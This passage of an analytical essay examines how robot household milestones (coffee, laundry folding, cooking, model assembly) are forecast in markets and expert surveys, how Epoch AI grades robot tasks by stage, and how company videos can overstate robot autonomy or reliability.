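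This makes it hard to compare the two questions. In spring 2025, Manifold traders gave the coffee test an 80% chance of being passed before 2030 and the cook a 28% chance of arriving before then. Cooking 20 dishes is harder than making coffee, and Epoch AI found that most tasks in which robots handle objects were still largely confined to the laboratory. But some of the 52-point gap must come from the difference between publishing one successful visit and demonstrating a 1% failure rate, and we can't tell how much from the prices.

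A loose question will probably get an answer, because a company can film a robot in a rented house in one afternoon and the person settling the question can watch the result. But a YES might mean only that the company had tried often enough. A YES on the cook question would be impressive, but a NO in January 2030 could mean either that robots still couldn't cook or that nobody had paid for 300 dinners.

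More detailed criteria don't always help. When a user offered better-defined criteria to the creator of the market on Marcus's 2029 predictions, the creator replied that precision might not bring the result any closer to the right answer. The coffee criteria support this, since they describe filters and kettles at length but don't specify the number of attempts.

A better compromise would fix the number of attempts and require the team to report them all. For instance, someone outside the company could choose ten homes, and the robot would pass if it made coffee autonomously in at least nine. Nine successes would show, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 61%. That would fall far short of proving that a household robot is reliable, but the team could not pass with one lucky video, and the test would take days rather than months.

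*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the later bet between Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, leaves the verdict to a panel of judges. A panel can settle arguments about the meaning of "competent" or "unfamiliar", but someone would first have to agree to test a robot in a kitchen.

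## Expert surveys about laundry, and a forecasting question about model assembly

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its list of tasks has included laundry from the start. The item reads: "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee."

Respondents estimate when a task will become feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. This definition avoids a problem with the coffee markets, which don't count a capable robot until someone documents it making coffee. But it makes the forecast hard to check, because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done in a year.

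### From 2022 to some time before 2033

The first survey ran in May and June 2016. Of the 352 researchers who took part, 30 answered the laundry question. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 5.6 years, around the start of 2022, according to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

The machine-learning researchers in the same survey expected machines to write a good high-school essay in 9.6 years and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 33.8 years. Contrary to what Moravec's paradox would suggest, they evidently didn't expect folding to be harder for machines than mathematics. They also expected robots to match a shop worker's folding about nine years before machines could do the whole job of a retail salesperson.

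The laundry date was almost certainly too early. Later in 2022, SpeedFolding took 109 seconds to fold a shirt it had trained on, and another year of work at a well-funded laboratory would probably not have made it as fast as a shop worker. But an event with a 50% chance of happening by some date should not have happened by then half the time, so one miss is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill.

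*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which a small group of researchers answered a question about laundry. Sixteen of them estimated the chance of success within a given number of years. The median estimate was 55% within ten years, or by 2029, and 92% within twenty. They disagreed widely about the ten-year chance, with a quarter giving 27% or less and another quarter giving 90% or more.

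AI Impacts repeated its own question in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 sample was much larger, with about 250 estimates for each task. Grace and colleagues list laundry among the tasks given at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, or by late 2033 and possibly well before. Respondents put installing the electrical wiring in a new house 17 years away. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, but it moved later for 11 of them, so the average is a poor guide to any single task.

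AI Impacts published the most recent survey, *AI Impacts' Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but it collected the answers in December 2024. The answers came before Physical Intelligence's espresso-making model and Sunday's folding trial in unfamiliar homes.

Its best-known forecast concerns *high-level machine intelligence*, which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 as the year by which this has a 50% chance of happening, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. Folding laundry is one of those tasks, so a consistent forecaster can't expect it later than high-level machine intelligence. This makes 2042 a very loose upper bound on the laundry forecast.

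### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of two questions about when a task will be feasible. Half estimate how many years it will take for the chance that the task is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimate the chance that it will be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Respondents gave different forecasts depending on whether the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years, or fixed the years and asked for probabilities. Someone with a settled view should describe the same curve in both cases. In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. Perhaps a question that mentions 50 years makes a distant date seem more reasonable. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they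 weight the two equally.

This matters for the 2016 laundry date, because an even split of 30 people would leave only about 15 answers of each kind.

Turning the answers into one date takes two more steps. First, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives every respondent a probability for every year. Then they average these probabilities for each year and find the year in which the average passes 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment.

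The combined forecast can differ greatly from an average of people's dates. Suppose three researchers are each certain of their answers, which are 5, 10 and 60 years. The average is 25 years. But after ten years two of the three curves have reached 100%, so the combined forecast passes 50% then, and it would do so even if the third researcher had said 600 years.

The wording can affect the answers much more than either the framing or the arithmetic. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, which sounds much like asking about every task. For occupations, Portfolio reports a 50% date of 2098 in the latest survey, 56 years later than for tasks.

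Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. One possibility Grace and colleagues raise is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, some of the researchers who forecast when machines could do every task were not considering physical tasks such as folding shirts.

The choice of respondents may also matter. Grace and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers and roboticists, surveyed separately, gave similar dates for high-level machine intelligence, but they warned that the groups could still differ on other questions. The two groups seem likely to differ on laundry, since roboticists have seen firsthand how robots struggle to grip cloth.

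### The robot against the shop worker

Robots clearly don't meet the speed requirement yet. Dyna's shirt-folding robot is faster than Sunday's Memo but still needs about 90 seconds per shirt. If a shop worker takes 20 seconds, which is only a guess, Dyna's robot takes four and a half times as long. The guess would have to be far too low for the conclusion to change.

Memo folds clothes well enough for a household, but whether it folds as well as a shop worker is still unknown. Its graders accepted matching edges up to two inches apart, which is fine for a bedroom drawer but would make a stack of jumpers look untidy on a shop's display table.

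Which clothes count depends on what "laundry" means here, because the item names a household chore but uses as its benchmark a person who mostly folds clean stock. The garments in Memo's trial cover much of what a clothing shop keeps folded, but not everything in a laundry basket. The condition of the clothes before folding also matters, since a shop worker is probably slower with a crumpled shirt from a dryer than with one a customer has just tried on.

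None of these folding trials included a shop worker folding the same clothes, though that comparison would be cheap to run. The robot and twenty employees from different shops could each fold the same 30 crumpled garments, and graders could score the stacks without knowing who folded which. The robot would pass if it was at least as fast and as neat as the median employee.

A pass would settle the survey question, but a failure wouldn't, because under the definition of "feasible" a laboratory could reply that it would have passed with another year's work.

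### A model Ferrari

Another robot task in the 2016 survey was to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised hardware. The 35 researchers who answered gave this a 50% chance of happening within 8.4 years, by late 2024, which was a little later than their estimate for laundry. A question on Metaculus uses a similar task as part of a definition of general AI.

Metaculus opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* in August 2020, and a Manifold market of the same name copies its criteria. The criteria require a single unified software system to pass several tests. In one, human judges converse with the system for two hours and try to expose it as a machine, and they can send it images and audio as well as text. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

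The remaining clause requires the system to physically assemble a 1:8 scale model of the 1979 Ferrari 312 T4 Formula One car, or an equivalent kit, using instructions written for people. The system may use any suitable robot arms and hands, so the clause tests software more than hardware. One successful demonstration is enough.

The clause rules out a system that can only talk and write. Together with the word "unified", it is also meant to rule out a chatbot attached to a separately programmed robot. The criteria's example of a unified system is one that can report on its progress and identify objects while it builds the model.

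Assembling a detailed model kit requires several abilities that folding laundry does not. The robot has to find the small part shown in a drawing among many similar ones, hold it in place while fastening it, and keep track of what it has already done. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a robot can refold a shirt, but a snapped plastic part has to be repaired or replaced.

Having many steps makes this worse. If a kit takes 200 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the kit in only about 13% of attempts (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 82%. Both figures assume that steps fail independently and that the robot can't recover from mistakes.

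### How the car can set the date

The Metaculus question resolves only when one system has passed every test, so the date depends on the hardest test. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 90% chance of passing the thinking tests by 2030 and a 40% chance of assembling the model car by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 36%. If a breakthrough in reasoning then makes it certain that a system will pass the thinking tests, the forecast rises only to 40%, and it can't go higher until robots improve.

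In February 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus, from 1,499 forecasters, was April 2030. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. A year later, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median was April 2033, and by mid-March 2026 it was September 2032. A list of AGI questions that Metaculus published in July 2026 gives October 2032.

The forecast date moved more than two years later, which is odd because AI systems became much better at programming and mathematics over the same period. The robot clause could explain the shift if forecasters came to expect assembling the car to be the last test AI passed. But several hundred people had joined the question, and others may have changed their minds about the conversation test, so it's impossible to tell from the dates alone how much the car contributed.

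Metaculus has another question, about "weakly general" AI, that includes no robot task. Its date on the July list is August 2028. The four-year difference between the questions is a rough upper estimate of how much time forecasters think assembling the model car adds, because the weaker question is also easier in other ways, including its conversation test.

The main objection to the model assembly clause is that people quote the question's date as a forecast of when machines will think as well as humans. A system could do nearly all mental work and still not count because it couldn't assemble a toy car. People who want to know when office jobs will change, or when AI will run its own research, need a forecast of a different event.

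This objection seems right about how people use the date, but it is a less convincing reason to remove the clause. Much human work is physical, and a question about *general* AI can reasonably include some of it. Publishing two dates, one with the car and one without, would be better because readers could see how much the clause changes the forecast.

As with the coffee test, a team could train a robot for each of these tests separately. The car clause is especially open to this because a robot trained on a single kit needs to succeed only once. The clause describes the assembly as an example of "general robotic capabilities", which gives Metaculus some grounds to reject such a robot, but a single success wouldn't show whether the robot had general capabilities or had only been trained on that kit. The LEGO item is stricter on this point because it covers *any* set.

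It may also be a long time before anyone tries to build a robot that assembles model Ferraris, since few companies would profit from one, while a laundry robot has obvious customers.

### Robot questions on other panels

The closest recent equivalent is a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results. One question describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, which seem to include household robots.

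*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the survey's slow scenario is optimistic. The post compares that scenario with a forecast by Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for bullish views on robotics, who doesn't expect a general-purpose humanoid for household chores until around 2035.

Readers can't get a date for a household robot from the scenarios, because each one also covers scientific research, novels and much else. A panelist who expects excellent software but clumsy robots has to pick whichever scenario fits best overall.

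*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes a further problem with the wording. Respondents were asked what percentage of panelists will choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate could give the same answer because they expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and the institute would then report a 23% chance of rapid progress.

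Other recent surveys collect opinions about robots more than predicted dates. According to The Robot Report, 77% of technologists in a study by the engineering association IEEE agreed that humanoids would at first bring some fun to the workplace and then become like ordinary co-workers "with circuits".

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made more measurable forecasts about software. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centres. In 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists also forecast the *time horizon* of AI systems as measured by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Neither summary mentions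 a dated forecast for a robot doing a household task.

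## Grading tasks by stage instead of pass or fail

A prediction market settles as YES or NO, so a robot that does most of a chore counts the same as one that can't start it. In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain defined 14 tasks in industry, the home and navigation, and placed each in one of five stages according to what robots had shown they could do.

### How the grading works

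Each task has a written definition with tolerances, such as the tenfold time limit for folding laundry. A robot that assembles furniture may take about four times as long as a person, but it must not have trained on that model of furniture, and the finished piece must be sturdy enough for normal use.

Rivière and Denain then collected evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They considered only autonomous robots, which excluded most industrial robots because those follow scripts or are controlled by a remote operator. For each task they judged whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not.

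The tasks were chosen partly because enough demonstrations existed to assess them. This probably makes robots look slightly better than they are, because a chore that no company has filmed can't get a low grade.

The five stages are:

- **Early research:** robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- **Significant limits in the lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
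- **Validated in the lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the work in the real world, but in few places or under restrictions.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the work commercially, safely and well enough to be worth the money.

| Task | Some of the conditions | Grade, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
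| Connect cables inside a PC | Three kinds of cable in a cramped case; the computer must start | Significant limits in the lab |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | No training on that model | Early research |
| Insert small objects | New keys, straws or cards, not the ones used in training | Significant limits in the lab |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Good enough to replace a worker | Validated in the lab |
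| Pick items of varying weight and fragility | Over 99% reliability | Production deployment |
| Cook simple meals | Three kinds of dish, plus learning new recipes | Early research |
| Water plants | New plants and pots; a little spilling allowed | Significant limits in the lab |
| Clean a kitchen | Visibly clean, not spotless | Significant limits in the lab |
| Take out the trash | Remove the bag, close it and carry it to an outdoor bin | Significant limits in the lab |
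| Fold basic laundry | Up to ten times a person's time | Validated in the lab |
| Tidy a bedroom | Put things away and make the bed; no sweeping or mopping | Validated in the lab |
| Transport a person in a building | Several floors, with lifts and doors | Pilot deployment |
| Deliver food | At least 500 metres, in up to twice a person's time | Pilot deployment |
| Manoeuvre underwater | At least 50 metres deep; no handling of objects | Production deployment |

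All three navigation tasks had reached some form of deployment, while none of the six household tasks had.

### Cooking simple meals

The cooking task covers a salad, a pasta dish and a simple sandwich such as a BLT. The robot has to do any chopping and peeling, and it may use ordinary kitchen appliances. The food can be mediocre, as long as the pasta isn't badly overcooked. The robot must also learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, so a robot that can make spaghetti bolognese should quickly pick up carbonara.

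By February, robots had shown several separate cooking skills. Professional chefs were using a pair of robot arms called Zippy to cook meat on a griddle at about 60% of human speed, but people peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. Other robots had made an omelette, cooked shrimp in a pan, and made a peanut butter sandwich, though the sandwich took two and a half times as long as it takes a person. Apart from specialised kitchen machines, none had made pasta or a salad. None had shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few examples, which Rivière and Denain gave as the most important reason for the early-research grade.

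Cooking was graded at the same stage as one other task, furniture assembly. In the best furniture demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person put in all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. More robots had cooked than had built furniture, but the cooking task was harder because it also required the robot to learn new recipes. Without that requirement, cooking might have been graded a stage higher with no change in what robots could do, so the grade depends heavily on how the task is defined.

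Robots have since made more complete dishes. In August, *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided a tomato-and-egg stir-fry between two robots. One fetched the ingredients from a refrigerator, cracked the egg with an egg cracker and stirred it. The other chopped the tomatoes, cooked and seasoned everything, and put the food on a plate. Each robot completed its half in four of ten attempts. If success on the two halves is independent, the robots would complete the whole dish about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

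Salt caused the most trouble in the second half. It barely changes how the food looks, so a robot that relies on its current camera view can't tell whether it has already added any. Versions of the system without a record of completed steps tended to add salt repeatedly or leave it out, and failed all ten of their attempts.

Timing is another difficulty specific to cooking. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on making a grilled cheese sandwich. The robot had to cook each side for between 30 seconds and three minutes, so it had to remember when it had started. In October, *Vela* (2026) described a robot making an egg cake from ready-made batter, but the test scored each of four stages separately, which is weaker evidence that the robot could make the whole dish.

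None of these results meets the learning requirement. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their model on demonstrations of each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) comes closest. It describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had recorded no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. When a person talked it through the steps, it did much better. After several of these sessions, the company trained the part of the system that generates instructions to give the same guidance. The robot then did the task autonomously, with no new teleoperation needed to teach it.

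According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, the success rate in one early air fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after a researcher spent half an hour refining the wording of the instructions. An owner might find it easier to talk a robot through a recipe than to steer it through ten demonstrations, but most owners wouldn't know how to reword an instruction that failed.

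Putting a potato in an air fryer is also much simpler than learning to make carbonara. The accompanying paper, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the model could press the plunger of a French press and scoop rice into a cooker without training on either task, but that simply asking it to do a long new task would not work.

Moving cooking up to "significant limits in the lab" now seems defensible, since robots have turned whole ingredients into a plated dish. A strict grader could still keep it at the early research stage, because no robot appears to have learned a new meal from a few examples.

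### Cleaning a kitchen

Rivière and Denain divide kitchen cleaning into three parts: loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and removing visible debris from cooking surfaces. The robot has to use ordinary cloths, brushes and sprays.

Figure had come closest on the dishwasher. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a four-minute run across a full-sized kitchen with no resets or human help. The humanoid emptied the dishwasher, put the dishes in cabinets, reloaded the machine and started it again. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, puts the total at 61 separate actions. But the robot handled only larger items, not forks or knives, and Figure had not shown it working in other kitchens.

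Physical Intelligence's robots had wiped counters, scrubbed a greasy pan and put things away, in some cases in homes that weren't in the training data. Rivière and Denain thought the dishwasher and countertop parts were each close to "validated in the lab", but they gave the whole task a lower grade because no single robot had done all three parts. This seems fair, since few households would buy a separate robot for each part.

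A month later, Torne and colleagues published a test that combined most of the work. One robot had to wipe and dry the counter, put food in the fridge, wash dishes with soap and running water, and put clean dishes in cabinets. A typical attempt had about eight parts and could last up to 15 minutes. The model's text memory and short video memory both helped. Without the video memory, the robot sometimes lost track of how long it had been washing a plate and got stuck on that step.

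The robot never loaded a dishwasher, so the grade stays the same under a literal reading of the definition. But someone who washes up by hand would consider the kitchen clean. If the definition allowed washing by hand, the objection that no single robot had done everything would mostly no longer apply, and the grade would depend on how reliably this robot worked.

### Why transfer matters more than speed

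Rivière and Denain's main finding is that useful work requires skills to transfer to new tasks and settings, which most demonstrations don't show. Most show a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting. For instance, when Physical Intelligence's robot used a key, it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless a test shows it.

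They consider speed a smaller problem, as with laundry, although robots typically take three to ten times as long as people.

A warehouse robot often doesn't need to transfer its skills to many new situations, because the company can arrange the building around it. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items as different as books and bags of Skittles at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and signals for human help with items it can't handle. People can't rearrange their homes like this, and they won't want to retrain a robot after buying new pans.

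Transfer can also mean several things. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot may find a new kitchen easier than the same kitchen in an unfamiliar state, such as with a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto the plates. They found no tests of these changes. *From Foundation to Application* (2026), on the model LingBot-VLA-2.0, improves on this by reporting results separately for familiar and unfamiliar conditions. But its unfamiliar refrigerator test changes both the robot's starting position and the types of object, so it can't show which change causes more trouble.

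Rivière and Denain attribute the better grades for navigation mainly to its tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course while crossing a room, but not while reaching for a glass. Navigation also rarely requires a robot to control how hard it presses on anything, and training in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Most robots that carry people or goods inside buildings work in places that someone has already mapped, and their ability to work in new buildings is largely untested. The autonomous wheelchairs at Narita Airport in Japan may even follow fixed routes. Like Vulcan, these robots benefit from a controlled environment.

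Navigating a home is also harder than crossing a mapped building. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday, says that a robot clearing a table has to remember where the dishwasher is after it leaves the camera's view. Sunday trained its robot on 3D scans of more than 500 homes to teach it how homes are laid out, rather than "simply exploiting familiarity".

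### How consistent the grades are

This method lets people dispute a grade by pointing to its conditions. Someone who thinks the kitchen grade is too low has to show one robot doing all three parts or explain why the definition should change.

But the stages depend on judgement, and Rivière and Denain don't always apply them consistently. They put watering plants above early research because robots had attempted every core part of it. They gave taking out the trash the same grade because it is simpler than cooking or furniture assembly, even though no robot had closed a trash bag or removed one from an indoor bin. Under the rule they used for watering plants, taking out the trash belongs in early research.

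They also graded transporting a person as a pilot deployment by combining evidence from several robots, although no single robot had shown every required ability. For the kitchen, they treated the same gap as a reason for a lower grade. The difference may be justified, since the wheelchairs were already carrying passengers, but the stage definitions don't specify when evidence from different robots can be combined.

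Much of the evidence on household tasks is company video, some of it sped up by varying amounts. For deployed robots, Rivière and Denain sometimes infer reliability from continued use. They conclude, for example, that underwater robots must be well above 99% reliable because customers have used them for years, although the makers publish no official reliability figures. That is plausible, but robots can also stay in use because people help them. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months and reported that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

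The lower three stages of the scale depend on what robots can do, but the upper two depend mostly on whether anyone uses them. A capable robot would therefore stay in the lab if it cost too much, and a more limited one could reach customers if its job were narrow enough.

### Laundry and tidying after February

Laundry now has the strongest case for a higher grade. Dyna's paid towel folding arguably already counted as a pilot with limited scope, but Rivière and Denain kept the grade at "validated in the lab" because no robot was folding the full range of basic clothes commercially. Since then, Weave's robot has folded clothes in a laundry shop and Sunday's has folded them in unfamiliar homes. The shop trial would justify "pilot deployment" for folding, but not for the whole chore.

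The original grade for tidying a bedroom relied mostly on π0.5, a model Physical Intelligence had trained on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, it often failed on the first try. In September, Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes it had kept out of the training data. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Helix 2.5 completed the whole task in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a similar model that had not first been trained on recordings of people.

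Figure reported these numbers itself, but 30 homes is a much broader test of transfer than Sunday's five. The stage definitions do not put a number on "reasonable reliability", so a robot that fails 44% of the time could count as either validated in the lab or significantly limited. Either way, a test in 30 homes is not a deployment, so Figure's result does not justify moving tidying to the pilot stage.

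Companies have started to claim household deployments too. According to R&D World's *UniX AI's new robot can tackle your household chores*, UniX AI announced in April that its Panther robot had begun working in real homes, where it made beds, cleaned and prepared breakfast. The evidence was a company statement and a video. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids to provide a home-cleaning service. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years. A paying customer would be a reason to raise a household task's grade to "pilot deployment" only if the robot did the cleaning autonomously.

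## How a milestone is claimed too early or redefined

People who watch a company's video often can't tell whether the robot worked autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checks whether ten videos from six robot makers were labelled with this information. Figure labelled three as autonomous, AgiBot partly labelled one, five from other companies had no label, and the site could not check the last one. None of the makers indicated when a person was steering. The sample is small, the site is little known, and a missing label doesn't prove that a person was steering.

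A video can also hide how long the robot took, how many attempts it needed, and what people did before the camera started.

### What viewers don't see

The best-known case of hidden teleoperation is a short video that Elon Musk posted in January 2024 with the caption "Optimus folds a shirt". It shows Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, taking a shirt out of a basket and folding it on a table. Figure had shown its robot making coffee a week and a half earlier and had stressed that it was autonomous, so viewers had some reason to assume the same of Optimus.

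New Atlas' *Busted* reports that within about three minutes a viewer of Musk's shirt-folding video pointed out a control glove at the edge of the picture. The robot was copying the movements of someone just off camera. The Independent's *Musk's video of Tesla robot folding shirts* quotes the "important note" Musk added some 20 minutes later, which said that Optimus "cannot yet do this autonomously" but certainly would.

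Musk had never claimed that the robot was autonomous, and he corrected the impression within half an hour. The video also showed that the robot's hands could fold a shirt if a person controlled them. But as New Atlas points out, several companies had hardware that good, and the open question was what the robots could do by themselves.

Earlier robot demonstrations had also relied on human operators. Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes 'Autonomous' Robot Look Cooler With Sped-Up Video* describes a robot vacuum cleaner that American exhibitors showed at a technology fair in Moscow in the 1950s. It seemed to work by itself, but a man steered it from behind a two-way mirror. Much later, Stanford researchers filmed the PR1, the forerunner of the PR2 that fetched coffee and folded towels. The robotics site Hizook complained that a person had teleoperated the robot throughout and that the film seemed to be sped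 up many times, and called for on-screen labels. Gizmodo noted that spring that robot makers such as the Chinese company Astribot had started to label their demonstrations as autonomous after the Optimus video.

In October 2024, Tesla released a video of its Optimus robot walking around, handing out food and climbing stairs. Small labels in the corner showed that Tesla had sped up the footage by two, eight or ten times. The word "autonomous" also appeared for most of the video, but disappeared when the robot reached the stairs. Gizmodo took this to mean that a person was controlling the robot there, and Tesla did not answer its questions.

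A viewer who notices the playback speed can work out how long the robot took. Ars Technica suggests that a robot shown at double speed could be taking twice as long as a person, but this is right only if the robot looks as quick as a person in the sped-up video. If it still looks slower, it is taking more than twice as long. A cut is worse than a change of speed because viewers can't tell what happened during it. The robot may have dropped the shirt, and someone may have picked it up. Holson seems to have made the same judgement in his second set of tasks, where he allowed sped-up videos but still banned cuts.

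A demonstration can also make a robot look more capable than it is by using only objects it has been trained on. In May 2026 a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and put them into a chute. Galbot had to train the robot on every new item, which the company said took five minutes, but someone watching it pick up one box after another might conclude that it could pick up any box. The extra training is little trouble in a warehouse with a fixed catalogue, but it would be a nuisance in a kitchen after every trip to the shops.

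At an Nvidia conference in March, several roboticists told Understanding AI that the most impressive demonstration came from Generalist, whose robot put a phone into its box and took it out again. They were impressed mainly because Generalist said it had prepared for only a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. If so, the skill transferred to a new room, though not necessarily to a new phone.

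Laundry is the clearest example of treating the easy part of a task as the whole. Companies claim that their robots can do the laundry, although published tests cover little beyond folding. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, Fung (2026) finds that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole process. A reader of Holson's blog broke the chore into 13 steps, one of which was folding. The first was searching the house for children's socks, and others involved the detergent and the lint screen.

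People sometimes take a robot's ability to fold laundry as a sign that it could do any chore. Holson wrote his first set of tasks partly to correct this mistake. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Scientific American that a robot's good performance at one thing "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told Ars Technica that many start-ups "kind of prey on" this mistake to raise money.

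People can also do part of the work before the robot starts. Musk also conceded in his note that the robot had needed "a fixed table with box that has only one shirt", so it never had to choose a garment or pull it free from the others. Some of Holson's footnotes rule out this kind of help. The paper towels for the window have to start on the roll, "not pre-torn and pre-wadded", and the inside-out t-shirt has to start in a wad. Between attempts, someone usually puts everything back, which is normal in a laboratory, but at home the robot's owner would have to do it.

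### One good take

Suppose a company films its robot five times and posts the best attempt. If the robot succeeds 52% of the time, as Physical Intelligence's robots did on average in Holson's games, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.48⁵ ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

A robot with a 99% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the company would get a good video with either robot. Someone who thought the two robots equally likely before watching should still think them almost equally likely afterwards (49% to 51%).

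| True success rate | At least one success in 5 takes | At least one success in 20 takes | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | Practically never |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 0.001% |
| 52% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 4% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Even a very unreliable robot can look capable on video if its makers film enough takes. If the robot succeeds 5% of the time, they would need 59 takes for a 95% chance of at least one success. At three minutes per take, that is about three hours of filming, plus the time to reset the scene.

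Attempts in the same room are probably not fully independent. If a misplaced lamp makes the robot fail, the robot will keep failing until someone moves the lamp, and may then succeed every time. The 97% is therefore less exact, but the video is no more informative, since viewers don't know about the lamp.

Based on the last column of the table, a better video would show five attempts in a row without a cut. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would complete all five in 95% of sessions, and one that succeeds 52% of the time would do so in only 4%, so the better robot is about 25 times as likely to produce a perfect session. This comparison holds only if the company announces the session beforehand. If it can film as many sessions as it likes and post one, the 52% robot has an even chance of a perfect session within 18 tries.

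Physical Intelligence published its average success rate of 52% alongside the videos, so it did not mislead anyone about reliability. Without that figure, a viewer could have assumed that the robots did all ten counted tasks reliably. If every task had a 52% success rate, five takes of each would have given the company a 77% chance of filming at least one success on all ten ((1 − 0.48⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 0.77). The real rates must have varied by task, and the average doesn't show which chores the robots did well.

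Some coverage left out the caveat. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 challenges but does not mention the 52%. Harvey (2025), in *The Robot Olympics Are Here*, also omits it, though he warns that a good run is not a reliable product and that the robots would have to repeat it in many kitchens. A company's claim can thus become premature when other people repeat it without the caveat.

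### When critics raise the bar

People can also judge robots unfairly. According to Harvey, when a video shows a robot doing something flashy, commenters usually say it should wash the dishes instead, but they complain that it is doing it wrong when it tries.

Each complaint can be reasonable by itself. A dancing robot reveals little about dishwashing, and a robot that waves a sponge over a greasy plate has not washed it. But it is unreasonable for people to agree on a test and then decide it never counted only because a robot passed it. If they treat every success as proof that the task was easy, no result can count as progress.

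But sometimes a success does show that the task was a poor test, and chess is the standard example. People chose the task because they thought a machine would need some broader ability to do it, and it turned out not to.

To judge whether a critic has good grounds for redefining a milestone, it helps to ask for a reason that someone could check without knowing whether the robot passed. "A robot that folds towels still can't turn a key" qualifies because anyone can hand the robot a key and see, but "It's only folding" gives them nothing to test. The critic should also leave the old result on the record and admit what it showed, even if that was less than people had hoped.

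Holson's second set of tasks is a good case to test this on, because when he announced it, he guessed that the first set had been "too easy".

The best argument that Holson moved the goalposts begins with his claim that the first tasks would push the state of the art. Teams then won most of the medals far sooner than he expected. Making a sandwich was no easier than before, but a robot had now done it. Physical Intelligence had also done it without the touch sensors and nimble fingers that Holson thought necessary, which arguably makes the result more impressive. The new tasks also call for speed and strength, neither of which was among the four weaknesses he had set out to test. A team that had spent the autumn working on the first set might reasonably ask whether he would replace the second set too.

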